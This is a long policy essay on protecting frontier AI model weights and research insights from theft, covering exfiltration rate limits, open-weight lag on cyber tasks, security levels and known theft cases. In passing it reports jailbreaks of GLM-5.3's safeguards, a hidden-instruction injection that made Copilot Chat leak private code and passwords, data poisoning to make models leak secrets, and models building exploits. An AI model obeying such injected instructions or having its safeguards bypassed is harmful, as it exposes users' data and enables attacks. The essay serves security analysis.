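A 2-terabyte file takes 23 days to transfer out at 1 megabyte a second and 7.6 months at 0.1 megabytes a second. A longer transfer also gives the developer more time to notice it. The last two columns assume that an incomplete file is worthless and that the developer detects a theft after 200 days on average, the figure Merlevede and colleagues cite for successful attacks in general.

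| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Value left, four-month half-life | Chance of detection before the end | Value the thief can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 88% | 11% | 78% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 7.6 months | 27% | 69% | 8% |

The assumed chances of detection are probably too low, because a constant flow of data out of a closely watched system should be easier to spot than an ordinary intruder. Even so, the last row shows that ageing and detection together reduce the expected value of a theft far more than either would alone. A thief who completed a 7.6-month transfer undetected would still have a model worth 27% of its original value.

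These figures count the loss of value from the day the transfer begins, which suits a model already on sale. For a model that has just finished training, a better measure is the thief's head start, meaning the time between finishing the copy and the appearance of a free equivalent. In the earlier example, a free equivalent appears 236 days after training ends. If a thief began copying the day training ended, the transfer would take 23 days at the higher limit of 1 megabyte a second, leaving a head start of 213 days. At 0.1 megabytes a second, it would take 231 days and leave a head start of five days.

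Several developers have described controls of this kind. In May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower these limits over time until it would be very hard for a thief to remove a model before being detected. OpenAI goes further for models in training, which now have no live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI introduced this rule to contain the models, but it also removes one way to steal them.

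A very low limit on outbound traffic is easiest to maintain before release. A model that writes 50 tokens a second sends each reader about 200 bytes a second, so 0.1 megabytes a second is enough for 500 employees to read answers at once. A million customers reading at once would need 200 megabytes a second. After release, the developer can't keep its total outbound traffic near the lower limit, and has to rely more on controlling what data leaves than on limiting the amount.

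The same limit protects larger models for longer. A model with as many weights as Kimi K3, stored at one byte each, would take 10.6 months to steal at 0.1 megabytes a second. But the limit barely protects insights, because they take up little data. Fifty thousand lines of training code might fill 2 megabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send at the same speed.

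## Does the danger from a stolen model fade as fast as its commercial value?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra could, without human help, break into a simulated network with strong security controls. OpenAI had replaced the model two weeks earlier. That reduced the value of its weights to the company, but a hacker who stole them would still find them just as useful.

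This is the main objection to relaxing protection as a model ages: a hospital's computers are no safer because OpenAI has released something new.

A common argument is that a theft adds little harm once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. Safeguards don't change this much because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, people who hold a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them. Some open models barely need retraining. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from other open-weight models.

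Once an equally capable open model is public, a stolen model adds little to the danger that unprepared defenders already face. The stolen model can still add danger if the open one is as good overall but lacks the particular ability that makes the stolen one dangerous. A model stolen before the open release can also be used to attack defenders while they are unprepared, and the later release doesn't undo those attacks.

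### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The lag between open-weight and closed models is best documented for cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's earlier, unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

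One of AISI's two types of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at each level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The simulated network also had no defenders.

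In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its August release puts that level in January or February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues, however, liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without help. The two findings are compatible because two models can both build complete exploits but differ in how well they do it.

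| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | Barry, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI, three newer networks | About 5 months |

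The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which counts Mythos 5 as the frontier model of June 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier has broadly held since July, although open models have become much better at hacking in absolute terms.

These lags are close to the four-to-eight-month lag for general ability. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version still has 17% to 37% of its starting revenue share after four to seven months. The danger from a stolen model therefore seems to outlast most of its commercial value, though only by a few months if the open model really is equivalent.

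The danger from a stolen model may fade more slowly than its commercial value. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted way in, which both Astra models broke into in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a thief would. It had not yet tested other developers' newest models on Zero Energy, so some of them may also have this ability. But in early December, a thief with GPT-6 Astra's weights would have had a capability that AISI had not found in any open-weight model.

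### What about biology?

Evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a research organisation, put GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which measures its safeguards rather than its knowledge. Neither result provides a series of lags like AISI's.

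A lag on benchmarks is also a weaker guide to danger in biology than in cybersecurity. A test on a simulated network shows whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but answering biology questions is further from carrying out a biological attack, which also takes laboratory work. Developers test the danger more directly with uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers are unlikely to repeat them for every open-weight release.

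In early 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If open models lag in biology by as much as they do elsewhere, they reached the same point before the end of that year. In that case, stealing a model of that generation would now add little danger. A theft would be more worrying if it gave the thief a dangerous ability that only newer closed models have.

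### Time to prepare

Defenders can prepare during the months before a dangerous ability spreads. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when capable models are widely available.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can keep watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to keep a certain level of ability out of their reach, and that level costs less to attain every year. Toner thinks an indefinite ban would require ever more invasive surveillance and would still fail, and that the time before the ability spreads is better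 spent making attacks less damaging. This would include helping power companies and hospitals improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work on many viruses.

According to Toner, the two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay the spread of the ability and to forecast it sooner. Guarding weights delays the spread, but only until somebody publishes an equal model. A theft ends the buffer early for one attacker, and if nobody detects it, defenders go on planning as if they still had months. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

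Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread at all. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets from investing i dollars in computing is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, any given performance gets cheaper, which lets more people reach it (the access effect). The same improvements also give every budget better performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

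Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost falls threefold a year. A group with $100 million can train a model with that ability after 25 months, and one with $10 million can do so after a little over four years. But after 25 months, the leader's $1 billion budget can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Defenders who work with the leader can therefore search for weaknesses with a better model than the attackers have. Pilz and colleagues caution that this may not help in biotechnology, where attacking with an inferior model may still be much easier than defending with a better one.

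Publishing a model's weights ends this process early. If a developer releases a model with a dangerous ability after four to seven months, nobody needs $100 million to use that ability. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the buffer ends when the least cautious developer capable of building such a model publishes one.

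Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of a frontier model within a year. A small criminal group may lack the hardware to run a stolen frontier model, but within about a year it could probably run an equally capable model on a consumer chip.

### What is a three-month delay worth?

Suppose a new model can find a certain set of weaknesses in widely used software. Defenders get access to the model on the day training ends and fix 20% of the remaining weaknesses each month. A thief with the model would do $100 million of damage per month if none of the weaknesses were fixed, and proportionally less as defenders fix them. An equally capable open-weight model appears after six months.

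A thief who takes the weights on the first day does $100 million of damage in the first month, then $80 million, $64 million, $51 million, $41 million and $33 million in the next five, a total of $369 million before the free model appears. A thief who succeeds three months later does only the last three months of that damage, or $125 million. The delay therefore prevents $244 million of damage.

If defenders fix only 5% of the remaining weaknesses a month, the same three-month delay is worth $285 million, because the thief would have found more of them open. But it prevents a smaller share of the total damage, assuming attackers switch to the free model when it appears and keep doing damage at the same rate per open weakness. With a theft on the first day, total damage is then $500 million if defenders fix 20% a month and $2 billion if they fix 5%. The delay prevents 49% of the damage at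 the 20% rate and 14% at the 5% rate.

The delay would do almost no good if defenders waited for attacks before they fixed anything. The thief would find the same weaknesses three months later and do just as much damage.

The next table compares how quickly a model loses commercial value with how quickly the harm from stealing it fades. The middle column uses the twelve-week half-life from OpenRouter. The case where harm fades faster is the one described above. In the slower case, no open model has the dangerous ability for a year, and defenders fix 5% of the remaining weaknesses each month.

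| Month of theft | Commercial value left | Added harm, faster case | Added harm, slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 34% | 69% |
| 6 | 22% | 0% | 42% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 12 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The danger can fade faster or more slowly than commercial value, depending on what defenders do and what other developers publish. In both cases, the damage falls mostly on other people, such as the companies and hospitals that attackers break into. A developer that counts only its own losses stops paying for protection once it costs more than the losses it would prevent. If the danger fades more slowly than commercial value, a theft after six months would still add $389 million of damage that the developer doesn't count.

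### Do defenders use the time?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start on attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The head start lasted four to five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai gave defenders two more weeks by holding back the model's weights. If defenders fix 20% of the unfixed vulnerabilities each month, they can fix about a tenth in two weeks.

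Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users install the fix, and a published fix can help attackers in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws behind them and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each once the test environment was ready. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox delivers updates weekly.

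Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser, which failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Quick fixes can therefore still defeat a model that is good at finding flaws. In the example above, the monthly share should count only fixes that have reached users. That share could be far higher than 20% for browsers, but Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot change its defences that quickly.

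The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the head start mattered so much. A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. Attacks would have increased sooner, but little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert mostly stands by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but is more nervous about it and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert still expects people to muddle through, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for example, would also have to get victims to visit the page.

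That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence that an early leak would have done little harm, because defenders had already spent four months using Mythos to look for flaws when GLM-5.3 arrived, and nobody has seen what happens when attackers get such a model first.

### When do rules let protection end?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the reply about open-weight models in its security rules. The Code, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their most capable models against theft, but the commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. They must protect other models until they publish the weights or securely delete them, even if they withdraw the models from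 sale. The Code is clearer on this point than California's SB 53, which does not define "unreleased" weights.

The exemption makes sense if the open model is better at everything dangerous. It applies only if the protected model is inferior, so Mythos 5 would not be exempt merely because K3.1 Pro matched it on three simulated networks. But the Code does not specify which capabilities count. A developer could read it as a comparison of overall ability and stop protecting a model that is still unusually good at one kind of attack. Comparing the models on each dangerous capability separately would prevent that reading.

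The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a similar exclusion. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. A rule based on overall power would stop protecting GPT-6 Astra's weights as soon as a better all-round model was free to download, even if that model could not break into Zero Energy.

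## Should research insights be protected before weights?

A few research insights deserve stronger protection than a model's weights, but most probably don't. An insight is worth guarding closely if rivals can't see it in a product, only a small group of employees needs the details, and it will improve several future models. Researchers disagree about how many insights meet those conditions and how much a developer should slow its research to keep them secret.

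### Insights first or weights first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that insights needed the strongest protection years before weights did. He reasoned that developers were already working out the methods for much more capable models, so stealing those methods would help a thief more than stealing a current model. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would have done little for China, but stolen insights could help it as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs only about threefold.

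Aschenbrenner thought developers could keep such insights secret. Thousands of people at American laboratories had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the key details of a given breakthrough. A developer could vet those people and monitor them closely. Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though their employees could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an AI developer sells a product that its rivals can study.

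Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, suspects in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that protecting a large share of insights would cost too much because they are too easy to memorise and pass on. Weights, by contrast, are large, and few people need to handle them directly. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which billions of people rely on but very few ever have access to.

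Brundage also argues that insights are valuable only because they help people make better weights or use them more effectively, which requires hardware that governments can partly control. That control offers little protection if the thief is a rival laboratory that already has plenty of chips.

The two positions partly overlap. Brundage accepts that some insights are probably worth protecting for a while, and Aschenbrenner wanted developers to start preparing to secure weights immediately because the defences would take years to build. They differ mainly over what a thief needs. Secrecy is unlikely to last if the basic idea is enough, as it may have been for reasoning models. A developer has a better chance of keeping an insight from rivals if the thief needs the details, such as how to filter training data.

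One compromise is to bring weights up to SL5 when AI begins to speed up research about tenfold, and insights soon afterwards. This starts with the easier task, but any insight that leaks in the meantime can't be made secret again.

### How can an insight leak?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of what protecting insights would involve. They consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strong.

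They list 44 ways to take an insight. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and tampering with a supplier's software. The other six are new:

- drawing information out of employees in apparently innocent conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
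- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Most of the new methods would be useless for copying terabytes of weights, but a spy with a telescope might photograph the key equation on a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects that vibrated with the sound, such as a bag of crisps.

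Ordinary risks probably matter more. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. At the workshop, they consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat.

AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. This risk has probably grown, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

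### What does each level of protection require?

The experts strongly agreed that the main defence should be compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge among separate groups so that no single person or break-in reveals everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on the company's training data, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

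Without any protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on a laptop. The table shows what happens at each insight security level (ISL). Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | How Chen gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Two-step login, encrypted messages, software that detects intruders | Opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
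| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, security training, exit procedures for departing staff, sharing only with teams that need the material | Asks a manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal groups with codenames and their own secrecy agreements; no personal devices or removable storage; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff | A member of the other group writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
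| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each group, isolated networks, limits on travel, remote work and social media | Two people approve the summary, Chen's copy carries a mark that identifies the recipient, and software tracks any document based on it |
| ISL5 | Separate shielded buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Doesn't know who works on the recipe; an administrator passes on the question, and staff carry the reviewed answer over by hand |

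At ISL1, an attacker who tricks any employee into revealing a password can get the full recipe. At ISL3, an attacker who takes over all the data team's systems gets only the summary. At ISL5, a spy in one group learns nothing about the others, so the attacker must run a separate operation against each.

Chen also learns less at each level. With the full recipe, Chen might have noticed a mistake or found a trick that would have helped with the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the strictest separation particularly difficult in AI because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

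They expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, and many developers may already meet them. ISL3 would noticeably restrict how people work, although defence contractors already accept similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change the whole organisation and might require government help. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If their protection of insights was at a similar stage, they had yet to make the most disruptive changes.

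Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights merit protection, and they note that some may do more good if developers share them. A developer therefore can't use the levels to set priorities, only to see what protecting a chosen insight would involve.

The levels limit how far a developer can prioritize insights over weights. A developer can choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights, but the reverse makes little sense because each insight level builds on the weight measures at the same level. Moving money from weights to insights could therefore weaken the protection of both.

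### How much slower can research get?

Most of the burden of secrecy doesn't appear in a security budget. Brundage says that developers have to hire people and buy equipment, but that the main burden is slower research. Research slows because fewer people can see a problem and help solve it. Researchers who find the rules unbearable may also leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

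Brundage argues that no company could accept a slowdown of, for example, 50%, because none was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI model. If a developer had a four-month lead and its rival kept working at full speed, a 50% slowdown would erase that lead in eight months, while a 10% slowdown would take more than three years to do so.

Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories should accept a slowdown of about 10% for better security, because the country would be better off with 90% of its progress kept secret than with all of it stolen. The slowdown might hurt a laboratory that acted alone, but if every American laboratory slowed down equally, none would fall behind the others.

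This argument is sound if the alternative really is losing everything, but security usually changes the frequency of theft rather than preventing it completely. The expected-loss model gives a more general test. Let V be the value of the insights that a developer's research would produce at full speed, and let s be the share of that value lost because security slows the work. If h thefts a year each take a share k of an insight's remaining value, the developer keeps

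(1 − s) × V × (r + δ) / (kh + r + δ)

where r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which insights lose value. Cutting thefts from h₁ to h₂ a year is therefore worthwhile if the slowdown is smaller than

k × (h₁ − h₂) / (k × h₁ + r + δ)

The table uses a discount rate of 10% and insights with a half-life of two years.

| Thefts per year, before and after | Largest acceptable slowdown if a theft takes all remaining value | Largest acceptable slowdown if a theft takes a quarter |
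|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0.2 | 74% | 48% |
| 2 → 1 | 41% | 26% |
| 2 → 1.8 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.2 → 0.1 | 15% | 5% |

A 10% slowdown is easily worthwhile if it prevents most of a large number of thefts, but not if thefts are rare and each does limited damage, or if the new rules hardly reduce them. These limits probably allow too much slowdown for a single company, because a developer that slows down may lose customers and staff as well as insights, and its rivals may overtake it.

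It is still very uncertain how much the highest security levels would slow AI companies down. Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group trying to make SL5 possible, warned that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at AI companies. Government security clearances would also take too long, and many important researchers aren't US citizens. Thiergart gave no measurements, but the warning deserves some weight because it comes from someone who wants SL5.

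The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were also divided. They generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to how insights leak than to how far secrecy would slow researchers down.

### Why partial secrecy may achieve little

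When thefts happen more often than the crossover rate of about one a year, a small cut in the theft rate is worth more for weights than for an equally valuable insight, but a large cut can still be worth more for the insight. Brundage's doubts and Aschenbrenner's confidence can therefore both be justified, because Brundage thinks insights will keep leaking under any rules companies would accept, while Aschenbrenner wants far stricter rules.

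Suppose 2,000 employees know an insight worth $1 billion, and each gives it away on average once in a thousand years. The insight then leaks on average twice a year. This table shows how the expected loss changes as the developer reduces the number of people who know the insight, assuming the same half-life and discount rate as before and that a leak takes all the remaining value.

| People who know the insight | Thefts per year | Expected loss |
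|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | $817 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | $691 million |
| 50 | 0.05 | $101 million |

Removing the first 1,000 people saves $126 million, or $126,000 per person. Removing the next 950 saves $590 million, or about $620,000 per person. A developer that stops halfway therefore accepts much of the disruption for about 18% of the savings.

Limiting access also doesn't stop hackers from breaking into the systems where the remaining 50 people work. If they succeed once every two years, the expected loss is still $552 million. The developer would have to protect those systems too, and most measures that do so also help protect weights.

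These calculations support strict protection for a few insights over moderate protection for all of them. Good candidates would be methods that leave no trace in a model's behaviour and that a small team can apply for everyone else, such as a way of filtering training data. ISL2 is probably enough for an idea that hundreds of engineers must use every day, or that rivals will see when the product comes out.

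### What have thieves taken so far?

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. Ding wasn't convicted of taking any weights. Chip designs aren't algorithmic insights in RAND's sense, though some of the software may be.

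The Wire China reports that Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator questioned Ding by video call, had Ding sign a statement that the files were gone, and closed the case. Google discovered the rest only after a tip later that month about Ding's activities in Beijing, where Ding had presented a start-up to investors.

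About 19 months passed between the first uploads and that tip. Weights with a four-month half-life would have lost 96% of their value in that time, while an insight with a two-year half-life would have lost only 42%. Slow detection is therefore a bigger problem for long-lived know-how, because much of its value is left for the thief.

It is unclear whether anyone benefited from the files, since prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed them to anybody. Ding's search for work suggests that some know-how is hard to use elsewhere. A recruiter told Ding that Google builds most of its own systems, so its employees may not adapt well to other companies. An investment firm turned down one of Ding's earlier business plans because it lacked detail about how the technology would work. The recruiter and the firm were judging Ding's experience and plans rather than the files, but their responses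 fit Aschenbrenner's view that details matter.

When a business partner asked whether Ding could tell colleagues in China about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. That isn't a reliable statement of the law, but it shows why guarding documents is only part of the task, since logs of file transfers don't capture what a former employee remembers.

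A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew the theft would help it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret counts. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

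The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Research insights are hard to protect from this kind of leak because limiting how many employees could read the forum would have made it less useful.

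OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in in April 2023 but didn't inform law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Verdict reports that executives decided not to make the news public and believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out 15 months later, when two people who knew about the incident spoke to The New York Times.

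### Why known thefts are a biased sample

Both cases became public partly by luck. Google had closed its first inquiry before the tip arrived, and OpenAI had not told the public about its break-in. Brundage notes that a company may face no consequences for a theft the public never hears about, so it has little reason to announce one.

Clumsy thieves are also easier to catch. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An experienced intelligence agency would probably not advertise its access to Google's technology at an investors' event, as Ding did. Thieves who take documents also leave more evidence than people who pass on what they remember, so the known cases probably understate leaks through conversation and job changes.

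The number of thefts that stay hidden could change which asset to protect first. If these two thefts of know-how were the only ones at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2025, the rate was 0.17 a year for each company. In the earlier example, a small cut in the theft rate was worth more for weights than for the insight once thieves took the insight more than about 0.63 times a year. The true rate would be above 0.63 if fewer than about a quarter of thefts became public.

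That estimate assumes each theft took every insight the company had. A thief usually gets only some of them, so the rate for any one insight is lower. But nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public, and it could easily be less than a quarter. The known cases are therefore good evidence that know-how leaks, but they don't show whether the next dollar should go to protecting insights or weights.

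### Did closed models pull away from open ones?

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast provides another test. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected a few American developers to move far ahead of foreign competitors and open-weight models. Their secret methods would be worth having 10 or 100 times as much computing, or more, unless they leaked almost at once.

The lead in 2026 is smaller than that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms make computing about three times as effective each year and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together, these increase effective computing about 15-fold each year. At that rate, the lag of four to eight months between closed and open-weight models gives closed models 2.5 to 6 times as much effective computing. A tenfold advantage would require a lag of about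 ten months, and a hundredfold advantage about 20 months.

The result depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they make computing ten times as effective each year, which is Epoch AI's rough guess, the same lag is equivalent to a 4- to 14-fold difference in computing, and the top of that range would reach the bottom of Aschenbrenner's. But part of the lead comes from having more chips, so the contribution of secret methods alone should be smaller than these figures.

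The small gap doesn't refute the forecast, which depended on the secrets not leaking. Aschenbrenner also predicted that, without better security, key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, and he named reinforcement learning as one likely source. DeepSeek's R1, which relied on reinforcement learning, came out even sooner. But R1 is weak evidence of theft, because OpenAI's o1-preview had already shown rivals that the idea worked.

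Several other explanations for the small gap are at least as plausible. Followers may rely on distillation or on methods that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek publish. The real gap may also be larger than the measured one if leading developers are holding back much better models.

If theft keeps the gap small, protecting insights better could widen it considerably, but if followers mostly rely on distillation and published work, that protection would achieve much less and developers would do better to make distillation harder. The evidence for distillation is stronger. Anthropic and the US government have described specific distillation campaigns, while neither of the two known thefts of know-how has a documented link to a competing model.

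## Why build defences that take years if each model fades in months?

The same defences can protect successive models. By the time a model has lost half its value, its developer is usually running a successor in the same buildings, guarded by the same staff. A defence that costs too much for one model may therefore be worth building for ten, which is a good reason not to cut security spending just because models lose their value quickly.

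### The newest model is always fairly new

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, each worth $1 billion on its first day and each with a four-month half-life. The newest model's value falls to 50% of its peak, then returns to 100% when the next one arrives. Its average over the cycle is

(1 − 1/2) / ln 2 = 0.5 / 0.693 = 72%

and it stays at 72% for as long as the releases continue. After two years the first model retains less than 2% of its original value, but a thief who breaks in then will find, on average, newer weights worth $720 million.

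The average value of a developer's newest model, as a share of its peak, doesn't depend much on the exact figures. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a model every 51 days, so each might release one every 102 days. At that rate, with the twelve-week half-life from OpenRouter, the average would be 68%. It would be 42% if a developer released one model a year and each had a four-month half-life.

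Successive models are rarely worth the same. The table shows the newest model's average value as a percentage of the first model's value on its first day.

| Year | Each successor worth 25% less | All worth the same | Each successor worth 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 23% | 72% | 179% |
| 3 | 10% | 72% | 350% |

If successors keep gaining value, a developer that sizes its defences for today's model will have far too little protection by the third year.

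The same reasoning applies to the savings from a defence. Halving the theft rate from 0.2 to 0.1 a year reduces the expected loss on weights worth $1 billion from $84 million to $44 million, a saving of $40 million. A $300 million defence that did this would be a waste of money if it protected only one model, but if it protected every model in the series, it would pay for itself with the eighth, a little over two years after the first. Over five years it would save about $600 million, ignoring discounting and upkeep.

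### Security as capital that wears out

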